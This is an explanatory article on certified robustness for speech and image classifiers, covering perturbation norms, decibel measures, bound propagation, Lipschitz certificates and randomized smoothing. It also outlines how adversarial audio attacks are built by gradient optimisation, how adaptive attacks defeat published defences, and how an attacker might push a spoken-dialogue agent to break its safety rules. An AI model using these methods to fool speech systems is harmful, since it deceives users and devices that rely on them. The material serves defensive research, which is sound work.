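# Certified robustness for speech models and the problem of defining an inaudible perturbation

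## What a robustness certificate claims, and how speech reaches a model

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a precisely defined set can alter a machine-learning model's output for a given input. Most work concerns image classifiers, where a typical certificate covers every small alteration of the pixels in one picture. Certificates are scarce for speech models, which detect command words, recognise voices, transcribe speech and hold conversations. The changes most worth ruling out in speech are the ones people cannot hear, but researchers have no agreed way to measure inaudibility, a difficulty that has little to do with neural networks.

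Take a developer who claims that no inaudible noise can change what a voice assistant does. A proof of that sentence needs an exact output to compare, which might be a label, a transcript or the act of unlocking a door. It needs a set of sounds with a sharp edge in place of the word "inaudible". And "no noise" has to mean every sound in the set, including sounds that nobody has tried yet. For a recording x, a model f and a set S of permitted changes, the statement to prove is

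f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S.

A robustness certificate applies to one recording, so covering a thousand recordings takes a thousand proofs, and a new recording has no certificate until someone computes one. It also guarantees only that the output stays the same, so a model that mistakes "stop" for "go" can still be certified on that recording. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds at a given size of change.

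### Attacks, defences and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model err, that a person would not notice or would not find suspicious. The US standards institute NIST (2025) cites an early speech example by Carlini and Wagner, who could alter a waveform slightly so that a recogniser transcribed it as any text they chose. The suspicion criterion matters for sound because some attacks are audible. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, require only that the manipulated file sound benign to a listener, which is looser than requiring the perturbation to be inaudible. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Without Noticing*, point out that perturbations large enough to get past robust commercial recognisers often make the audio noisy or garbled. A proof about inaudible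 noise would not cover a hiss that the listener hears and ignores.

Attackers usually find these perturbations by optimisation. In the standard form that Ettenhofer and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

loss(f(x + δ), t) + α‖δ‖, with δ kept below a limit ε.

Here t is the text the attacker wants, the loss measures how far the model's output is from t, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and α sets how much weight quietness gets. The attacker computes the gradient, which is how the total would respond to a small change in each sample of the recording, and moves every sample slightly in the direction that lowers the total. The attacker repeats this step, often thousands of times.

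Computing exact gradients requires access to the model, which a white-box attacker has. NIST defines the white-box setting as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and includes adaptive attacks, which take the system's defences into account. Few people who want to fool a commercial assistant know this much about it. Researchers assume it anyway because they want to know how a system performs in the worst case, and because defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues, whose work NIST summarises, circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to them. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) reported that most speech defences proposed by then, including MP3 compression, had also failed against adaptive attacks.

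An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks tried against it so far, but new attacks keep appearing. Spider's Web's *Bot może usłyszeć polecenie, którego ty nie słyszysz. Konieczna nowa ochrona* (2026) describes DivNet, a system by Ying Meng and Qiang Zeng that alters selected weights of a speech recogniser so that a manufacturer can put a slightly different variant on each device. A recording built to fool one assistant may then fail on the next. This seems useful because so many devices run identical models and a new variant takes only milliseconds to make. But the claim is about how well attacks transfer between devices, whereas a certificate would have to show that no recording in some set can fool a given device.

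*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026), a paper on systems that detect fake voices, separates certified defences from empirical ones, which carry no formal guarantee against perturbations that are new or adapted to the defence. A certificate applies regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation. In *CluCERT* (2025), which deals with text, the certificate covers every sentence that differs from the original in at most d tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. Changes to text are easy to count this way, but sound has no equally obvious unit.

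### Sets of permitted changes

The set S in the formula is the perturbation set, the collection of changes that a robustness claim covers. A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of air-pressure samples. An attacker changes it by adding a second list of numbers, and the simplest perturbation sets limit the size of that second list. The two most common measures of size are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it limits their total energy. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single sample. All changes within a limit form a ball, and the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball for which the proof holds.

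A recording with three samples is enough to show the difference. Let x be (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), and compare two perturbations:

- a = (0.03, −0.04, 0.00) has L2 norm 0.050 and L-infinity norm 0.04.
- b = (0.03, 0.03, 0.03) has L2 norm 0.052 and L-infinity norm 0.03.

An L2 ball of radius 0.050 contains a but not b, while an L-infinity ball of radius 0.03 contains b but not a. The norm therefore determines which change counts as smaller, but neither norm determines which one a listener is more likely to hear.

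The gap grows with the number of samples. An L-infinity limit of 0.001 on 16,000 samples lets the attacker change every sample by up to 0.001, for an L2 norm of up to 0.126 (0.001 × √16,000), while an L2 limit of 0.001 caps the total change across the whole recording. A radius is therefore close to useless unless its norm is stated. The L-infinity ball is convenient for proofs because it is an interval for each sample, from the recorded value minus ε to the recorded value plus ε. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) pass those intervals into the model in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

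### One second of speech on its way into a model

Few speech models work directly on the waveform. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a keyword spotter with a typical design and settings for their experiments in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*. It takes one second of audio, sampled 16,000 times a second. Software cuts the samples into roughly a hundred overlapping frames. Each frame is 400 samples (25 milliseconds) long, and a new one starts every 160 samples (10 milliseconds).

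A Fourier transform then rewrites each frame as a mixture of pure tones. For each frequency, it returns two numbers that together encode how strong the tone is and where in its cycle it starts. Squaring both numbers and adding the results gives the tone's energy and discards the timing. The resulting table of energies, with time along one axis and frequency along the other, is called a spectrogram. Next, the software groups neighbouring frequencies into 64 bands on the mel scale, which are narrower at low frequencies and wider at high ones, roughly matching how the ear groups them. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's energy. The neural network receives these log-mel features, a calculated total of about 6,400 numbers for the one-second clip, and turns them into 12 scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the output.

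Ryou and colleagues, whose front end also filters the signal and tapers the edges of each frame, showed that the chain reduces to four operations: a matrix multiplication, a squaring, a second matrix multiplication and a logarithm. This helps with bound propagation, a family of proofs that carries a set of possible inputs through the chain by computing limits on every value layer by layer. Matrix multiplications are easy to track exactly. The squaring and the logarithm distort the set, and the logarithm distorts it most where there is least sound, so a tiny disturbance in a near-silent band can reach the network as a large one. Adding 0.0001 to a band with energy 0.000001 raises its base-10 logarithm by about 2, while adding the same amount to a band with energy 1 raises it by about 0.00004.

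So a ball of waveforms does not reach the network as a ball of features, and features cannot always be traced back to a single waveform, since different waveforms can share the same features. Park and colleagues conclude that a certificate for a ball around the waveform and one for a ball around the log-mel features can both be valid, but their radii have no common scale. If the software clips or rescales the recording after the perturbation enters, the proof covers the classifier and that step together. Park and colleagues ask researchers to state which object the certificate covers, where in the chain the perturbation enters, how the software sets the volume, and what processing follows. A proof about features does not establish the developer's claim about inaudible noise, which concerns sound in a room or in a file.

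Newer systems drop log-mel features. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) studies a spoken-dialogue agent modelled on Moshi, which takes in sound at 24,000 samples a second. A neural codec (a learned compressor) reduces this to 12.5 frames a second and replaces each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a fixed list of 2,048, for a total of 100 codes a second. Because the codec picks the nearest code, a small change in sound either leaves a code unchanged or switches it abruptly to another.

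### Decibels

Audio researchers rarely quote a raw norm. They prefer the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the signal x with the perturbation δ:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) decibels.

A perturbation with one tenth of the signal's amplitude gives a ratio of 10, whose logarithm is 1, so the SNR is 20 dB. At one hundredth of the amplitude, the SNR is 40 dB. A higher SNR means quieter noise, so a certificate with a lower SNR is stronger.

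The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) corrects one defect of the L2 norm, which, as Olivier and Raj note, grows with the length of the utterance. Ten seconds of steady hiss have about 3.2 (√10) times the L2 norm of one second of the same hiss, though the hiss is no louder. The SNR is the same for both if the speech is equally steady. If the software doubles the amplitude of every recording before it adds the perturbation, a certificate with the same raw radius covers noise that is 6 dB fainter relative to the speech. Park and colleagues therefore want the volume setting documented.

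Some decibel figures are not SNRs. Ryou and colleagues compared the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the signal, and quieter perturbations get more negative numbers on their scale. The two measures can rank perturbations differently. In the three-sample example, perturbation a is quieter by SNR, at 20.8 dB against 20.5 dB for b, but b is quieter on the peak scale, at −24.4 dB against −21.9 dB for a. Shamsaie and Modarressi set zero at the masking threshold, the level below which a model of hearing predicts that existing sound hides an added one. Readers comparing decibel figures across papers therefore need to know which formula each paper used.

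SNR also allows a comparison between random noise and noise chosen by an attacker. *AudioJudge* (2025) added random noise to recordings of spoken chatbot answers and asked GPT-4o-Audio which of two answers was better, with ties allowed. At an SNR of 1 dB, which works out to noise with almost nine tenths of the speech's amplitude, the model kept 93% of its verdicts in one category, 85% in another and 73% of its ties. Chance would have preserved about a third. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner made the undefended recogniser DeepSpeech2 output a sentence of their choosing at an SNR of 30 to 40 dB, according to figures cited by Olivier and Raj. Their noise had only between about a hundredth and a thirtieth of the speech's amplitude. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but a good score in random noise should not count as evidence that a model can resist an attacker. An attacker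 searches for the direction that does the damage, which random noise almost never points in.

### What counts as the same output

Keyword spotting is in principle the easiest speech task to certify, because the model returns one label from a short list and an unchanged output means the same label. Speaker recognition is nearly as simple. The system either identifies a speaker from a list of enrolled people or decides whether a voice matches a stored one, and the proof has to show that this identification or decision does not change.

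In automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with length, as Olivier and Raj stress. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, ten-word strings, and a requirement that the output match one of them exactly would fail because of one extra "the". The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the number of words in the correct text. If somebody says "please open the door" and the system writes "please open a door now", there is one substitution and one insertion over four words, a WER of 50%. On a standard set of clean read speech, Olivier and Raj measured a WER of 9.7% for DeepSpeech2, and 27% after adding mild random noise.

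A certificate could in principle guarantee that the WER stays under some ceiling, but that might not satisfy the developer's customers. Deleting one word turns "Do not unlock the door" into "do unlock the door", which reverses the command with a WER of 20%.

Spoken dialogue is even further from having a fixed label, because the same question has many acceptable replies and the agent may also be right to stay silent. An attacker can try to make the agent give a particular reply, silence it, or make it break its safety rules. Shamsaie and Modarressi make the problem tractable by having an external judge sort replies into a finite set of meanings, and they certify the category. The wording may change within a category, so the guarantee is only as good as the judge and its categories.

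### Input size is not the obstacle

The size of recordings does not explain why speech certificates are scarce. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples a second has 160,000 values, about 6% more than the 150,528 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common format for image classifiers. Certificates exist for images of that size. NIST credits randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how often the results agree, with provable robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, write that randomized smoothing typically needs tens of thousands of noisy passes through the network for each input, and report that their own method reduces this by nearly a factor of ten. The one-second keyword clip has only about a ninth as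 many values as the image, but it is no easier to say which changes to it are inaudible.

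## Proofs for image classifiers

Researchers can certify image classifiers because they settled early on a perturbation set, the ball of small pixel changes, and then spent years developing proofs about it. These proofs use bound propagation, limits on the network's sensitivity, or randomized smoothing. All of them depend on how far the top class leads the second, which is called the margin when the network gives each class a score. The label stays the same as long as the margin is above zero, so the proof has to show that the margin is positive everywhere in the ball.

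Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In practice, the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods therefore compute a provable lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, no change in the ball can alter the label. The label may still be safe when the bound is negative, but the method has not proved it.

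### Carrying bounds through the network

A network small enough to check by hand shows how bound propagation works and where it loses precision. The "image" has two pixels, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and an attacker may move each of them by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden units, each with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
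- margin = h1 − h2 + 0.15

For the original image, h1 is 0.2, h2 is 0 and the margin is 0.35.

Interval bound propagation records the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. Here x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h1. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2. Combining the smallest h1 with the largest h2 gives a lower bound on the margin of 0 − 0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness.

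That combination can never happen, because h1 reaches 0 only if x1 is 0.5, and h2 reaches 0.2 only if x1 is 0.7. The intervals no longer record that both units depend on the same pixels.

Linear relaxation keeps that information by bounding each unit with a straight-line function of the inputs. CROWN and DeepPoly are two well-known methods of this kind. In the example, the input to h1 is never negative, so h1 equals x1 − x2 exactly. The input to h2 can have either sign, and the graph of the ReLU has a kink at zero. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the whole graph lies on or below the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so

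h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1.

Substituting this into the formula for the margin gives

margin ≥ 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.55.

A linear function over a box reaches its minimum at a corner, in this case x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5, where the right-hand side is +0.05. Because this minimum is positive, it proves robustness for the same network, image and ball on which the intervals failed.

The true minimum is 0.15. The bound is 0.10 too low because the straight line allows h2 to be 0.1 at that corner, when it is actually 0. Branch-and-bound removes this error by splitting the problem at the kink. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, then h2 is 0 and the margin is x1 − x2 + 0.15. If x1 + x2 is at least 1, the margin is 1.15 − 2·x2. Neither expression falls below 0.15 in the box, so a single split gives the exact answer.

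This image's label is safe up to a radius of 0.175, but linear relaxation can certify it only up to about 0.117, and intervals only up to 0.0875. A developer who used intervals would report half the network's robustness on this image because the bounds are imprecise.

In a real network, each kinked unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units can produce more than a billion. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which Melis and colleagues use, therefore apply linear relaxation first and split into cases only where the bound is still too loose. They still fail on ordinary networks. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on classifiers they had trained to resist attacks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and certified none of the ten.

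Developers who want a certificate therefore have to train the network so that its robustness can be proved. One way is to compute the interval bounds during training and penalise the network when the guaranteed margin is too small. Training with the linear bounds consistently gives worse results, even though they are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite research attributing this to the tighter bounds making the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise.

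Interval training alone lowers accuracy a lot, so recent methods combine it with training on attacked images. Melis and colleagues train a student network to imitate an attack-resistant teacher on attacked images, and add the interval penalty with a small weight. Reducing the weight raises ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but below a certain weight the network quickly becomes impossible to certify.

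### Limiting a network's sensitivity

A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of L, moving the image by a distance r changes the margin by at most L·r. The certified radius is then simply

radius = margin / L.

In the two-pixel network, the first layer stretches every vector by a factor of √2, the ReLUs don't stretch any vector, and the output layer stretches vectors by at most √2. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 2, and the L2 radius is 0.35 / 2 = 0.175. Raising x2 by exactly 0.175 brings the margin to zero, so no larger radius would be correct.

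The bound is exact here because the most sensitive direction of one layer lines up with that of the next, which rarely happens in larger networks. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard and that researchers normally multiply the constants of the layers instead. For twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is about 3,300, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 3,300 even if the network's true constant is far smaller.

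Designers avoid the blow-up by building layers that cannot increase distances. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine such layers with random noise inside the network and prove that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. A perturbation of size r can lower the top score by up to 2r and raise the runner-up by up to 2r, so the certified radius is a quarter of the gap between the two scores.

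For a network without internal noise, this kind of certificate takes one pass through the network and a division. But the restriction on the layers also limits what the network can learn, and *LipNeXt* (2026) names poor performance on large datasets like ImageNet as the main criticism of the approach. The paper responds with larger networks, of up to a billion parameters, tested at L2 radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, reports that adding artificially generated images to the training data has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and that each doubling of the training set for CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes) adds about 5%. Every gain needs twice as much data as the last, so according to the survey this probably can't continue indefinitely.

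The Lipschitz constant used in a certificate has to be a proven upper limit. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) report 78.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, with 90.1% accuracy on unaltered images. But they estimate the local Lipschitz constant of their image encoder with CLEVER, a method that samples the network's slope near an image and extrapolates. An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large. The 78.2% may well be close to the true figure, but it is not certified accuracy in the strict sense.

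### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires only the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, whereas bound propagation and Lipschitz limits require detailed knowledge of its layers. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the class that the base classifier f predicts most often becomes the prediction of a new classifier g. The certificate applies only to g, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g.

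The first certificate of this kind came from privacy research. Differential privacy adds noise to a calculation on a database so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of results. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. The noise ensures that no change in the ball can raise or lower the average score of a class by more than a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance. At worst, the top score shrinks by that factor while its rival grows by it, so, ignoring the allowance, the ranking cannot flip if the top score is more than e^(2ε) times the next one. With ε at 0.5, that threshold is about 2.7 times.

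Lecuyer and colleagues produced the first certificates for a large network on ImageNet. They certified 60% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.1, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 8.5 percentage points. They suggested that a system could act only on certified predictions and pass the others to a person, or that its developer could use certified accuracy as a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

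Their radius was smaller than it needed to be. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote. Suppose that f labels at least a share p of the noisy copies "dog", where p is above one half. An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts every noisy copy by δ. The proof must show that f still labels more than half of the shifted copies "dog".

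Nothing is known about f except p, so the proof assumes the worst classifier consistent with p. That classifier would say "dog" wherever this does the least good after the shift. An argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, identifies it. The worst classifier cuts the space of images in two with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and says "dog" only on the side that the cloud is moving away from. The problem then has a single dimension. If Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud, and the attack uses up ‖δ‖₂/σ of them. "Dog" keeps a share of

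Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The radius is 1.28σ when p is 0.9 and 2.33σ when p is 0.99. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the result is tight. For any perturbation larger than R, some classifier with the same p would change its answer, so proving a larger radius requires more information about f than the vote provides.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical L2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. But the noise spreads over 150,528 directions, so its typical size in the attacker's chosen direction is only about 0.5.

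### How sampling limits the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with a probability of at most α, which they set to 0.001.
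4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

If 9,900 out of 10,000 copies agree, the bound on p is about 0.9865 and the radius is about 2.2σ. These certificates are therefore statistical, and each has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Bound propagation and deterministic Lipschitz certificates don't have this risk.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If the true share is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ, so when they do all agree, the lower confidence bound on p is α^(1/n). For 10,000 samples and an α of 0.001, this bound is 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.2. No image can then have a certified radius above about 3.2σ, even if f gives the same label to every possible input. The limit rises very slowly with more samples. It is about 3.8σ with 100,000 samples, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

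More noise raises the ceiling but destroys the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured the following for the best σ at each radius:

| L2 radius | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

With σ at 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.95, so that classifier has zero certified accuracy at a radius of 1. These accuracies come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and small differences between ImageNet results mean little.

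Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Classifying it with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, so a deployed system can run much faster than certification. The certificate rules out a wrong label within the certified radius, but the system may abstain when the vote is close. An attacker who stays just inside that radius may be able to force abstentions by bringing the vote close to even.

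The base classifier must also classify noisy images accurately. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, while later researchers put a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still holds because it assumes nothing about f. At larger radii, the denoiser estimates the noise incorrectly and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). Training the classifier to handle these images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are much easier to classify than photographs. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as limited to small attacks and harmful to ordinary accuracy.

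### Certified and attack-tested accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Melis and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison for L-infinity balls because their attack-resistant teachers and certifiable students have the same seven-layer design. Radii are in steps of 1/255, the difference between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The attack-tested column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

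| Network in Melis and colleagues | Test images and radius | Unaltered images | Certified | Attack-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% |
| Student | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| Teacher | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | about 0% | 42.0% |
| Student | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 36.7% |
| Teacher | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | about 0% | 33.2% |
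| Student | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |

*LiST* points out that the true robust accuracy, which nobody can measure directly, lies between the certified and attack-tested figures. For the student at 8/255, these figures are less than a percentage point apart, so its robustness is known almost exactly. The teacher's true figure could be anywhere from about 0% to 42%, though it is probably near the top of that range. The developer gives up about 20 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images to know the student's robustness this precisely.

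The gap widens when the attack-tested network is larger. *Lipschitz Thinking* puts the attack-tested record on CIFAR-10 at 74% for the ball of radius 8/255. The highest certified accuracy for that ball in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4%, from a specialised Lipschitz network called SortNet. The attack-tested record took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The survey cites a projection that reaching the expected plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many, so attack-tested defences also have a scaling problem.

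For L2 balls on CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues list an ensemble of smoothed classifiers that certifies 60.2% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 39.4% at a radius of 1, with 72.6% accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the best results they list come from DensePure, a 2022 method that combines smoothing with a diffusion model. It certifies 67.0% of images at a radius of 1 and 42.2% at a radius of 2, compared with 37% and 19% in 2019. By their timings, DensePure takes 36 minutes per image and ordinary smoothing takes 3. At DensePure's speed, certifying the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test set would take about three and a half years on one machine.

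Dhar and colleagues report 41.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1, but their comparison table has problems. It lists 0% at that radius for ordinary smoothing with σ at 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues measured 37%. It also lists 10.8% for a variant called incremental smoothing at a radius of 1.5 with σ at 0.25. Under the usual formula, certifying a radius six times σ would take about seven billion unanimous samples per image. The claim that their method beats its competitors is weak until somebody repeats the experiment.

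Attack-tested ImageNet classifiers are evaluated on a much larger ball. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a Swin-L network with 79.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 62.3% under AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing an L2 radius by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the L-infinity radius it guarantees. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an L2 certificate would therefore need a radius of about 6.1 to cover the ball used for Swin-L, and DensePure's radius of 2 guarantees only about 1.3/255. DensePure's certified accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than Swin-L's attack-tested accuracy, even though its limit per pixel is only a third as large.

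### What a ball of pixels leaves out

All of these figures concern a ball, which is a conventional but poor stand-in for human vision. Cohen and colleagues explain that an L2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A single bright dot on a dark background would be easy to see. But nobody would notice if an entire 224 by 224 colour image were brightened by one level out of 255, and that change has an L2 norm of about 1.5, which puts it outside the ball.

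Small movements fall further outside the certified radius than brightening does. If a 224 by 224 colour image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the boundary by one pixel changes 672 values from one extreme to the other, for an L2 norm of about 26. Rotating a photograph by a small angle moves all of its edges in this way. Under the L-infinity norm, the brightening is small but the shift is not, because the values at the edge change by the maximum amount.

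These proofs also omit patches, such as Lecuyer and colleagues' example of a sticker on a road sign, which can change a few pixels by any amount. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels can have an L2 norm of up to about 35. Proofs against patches need a different perturbation set, such as all changes to a limited number of pixels. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks do not fit any norm.

Robustness inside the ball might still make a network classify images more as people do, which would extend the benefits beyond the ball. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to have it disagree with another. The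 average had to be 50%, because a person can agree with only one of two classifiers that give opposite answers. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These classifiers had no certificates, but they had been trained for robustness inside a pixel ball, and that training did not make them categorize the pictures as people do.

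The certified set can be a stretched ball instead of a round one. Hong and colleagues give each pixel its own noise level and divide the change to each pixel by that level before measuring the total, which makes the ball wider in the directions with more noise. With noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0 on two pixels and a p of 0.99, an attacker who changes only one pixel could change the first by up to 0.58 or the second by up to 2.33 without affecting the label. Researchers could in principle match the noise to perception if they knew how much change in each direction goes unnoticed, but Hong and colleagues choose the noise levels to improve certification. They also treat pixels independently, because describing how all pixels vary together would take about 23 billion numbers for an ImageNet picture.

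Even so, the round ball has been very useful. Researchers put pixel values on the same scale, use the same test images and report the same few radii, so results from different laboratories can be compared. Melis and colleagues can therefore claim an improvement of half a percentage point over earlier work, and readers can spot that a baseline in the table by Dhar and colleagues does not match the original. The ball is also a reasonable minimum requirement, because a classifier that changes its answer when no pixel moves by more than 2/255 has failed on a difference that hardly any viewer could see, however well it handles rotations and stickers.

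## Certification experiments on speech classifiers

A speech classifier returns one label from a fixed list, as an image classifier does, so robustness proofs for image classifiers carry over with few changes. Researchers have applied them to keyword spotters, speaker recognisers and fake-voice detectors. The resulting certificates cover only extremely quiet noise, which in one experiment was too quiet for an ordinary sound file to record. Bound propagation loses precision in the audio front end and again with every frame, while the guarantee from randomized smoothing gets weaker, relative to the speech, with every extra sample in the recording.

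### Bounds on the audio front end

In 2020, Ryou and colleagues published PROVER, a verifier that propagates linear bounds from the waveform to the label. The attacker may change every sample by up to a fixed amount, expressed in decibels relative to the loudest sample of the recording. At −80 dB, the limit is one ten-thousandth of that sample's amplitude.

The proof can lose its lower bound on a feature when it squares the Fourier transform's output and takes the logarithm. Suppose that one number from the Fourier transform is 0.1, and that the perturbation can move it anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3. Its square then lies between 0 and 0.09. The natural logarithm of 0.09 is about −2.4, but the logarithm of a number near zero can be arbitrarily low. The network's input could therefore be anything below about −2.4, and no later step of the proof can narrow that range.

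Linear bounds can also produce a negative energy, which has no logarithm. The usual upper bound on the square of x is the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve, here 0.2x + 0.03. The usual lower bound is a parallel line that touches the curve in the middle, here 0.2x − 0.01, which gives −0.03 at x = −0.1. Ryou and colleagues therefore use zero as the lower bound when the interval includes zero. When the interval lies just to one side of zero, they tilt the line so that it stays above a threshold of 0.00001.

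The mel stage helps a little because it adds up the energies of neighbouring tones, and the sum has a positive lower bound if any one of them does. If none does, the input to the logarithm still needs a floor. A floor of 0.00001 would put the feature in the example between −11.5 and −2.4, compared with an unperturbed value of −4.6. The deployed front end has to apply the same floor, or the proof applies to a slightly different model.

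With linear bounds on the square and the logarithm, a simple version of PROVER certified 86% of spoken digits at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. When Ryou and colleagues replaced those bounds with plain intervals, the shares fell to 61% and 20%.

### Bounds on a recurrent network

PROVER's keyword spotters use an LSTM, a network that reads one frame at a time and updates a memory. At each step, it calculates gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Each gate is the output of a sigmoid function, and the network multiplies it by another value, often the output of a tanh function, which lies between −1 and 1.

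These products are harder to bound than ReLUs, for which simple formulas give the best lines above and below. The product sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) depends on two numbers, and its graph is a surface that curves upwards in some places and downwards in others. The bounds have to be flat planes above and below this surface, and no formula gives the best plane. PROVER searches for a lower plane as follows:

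1. Pick 100 random points in the rectangle of possible values of x and y.
2. Use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the plane that runs as close as possible beneath the surface at those points.
3. Calculate the greatest depth to which the surface dips below the plane anywhere in the rectangle, and lower the plane by that amount.

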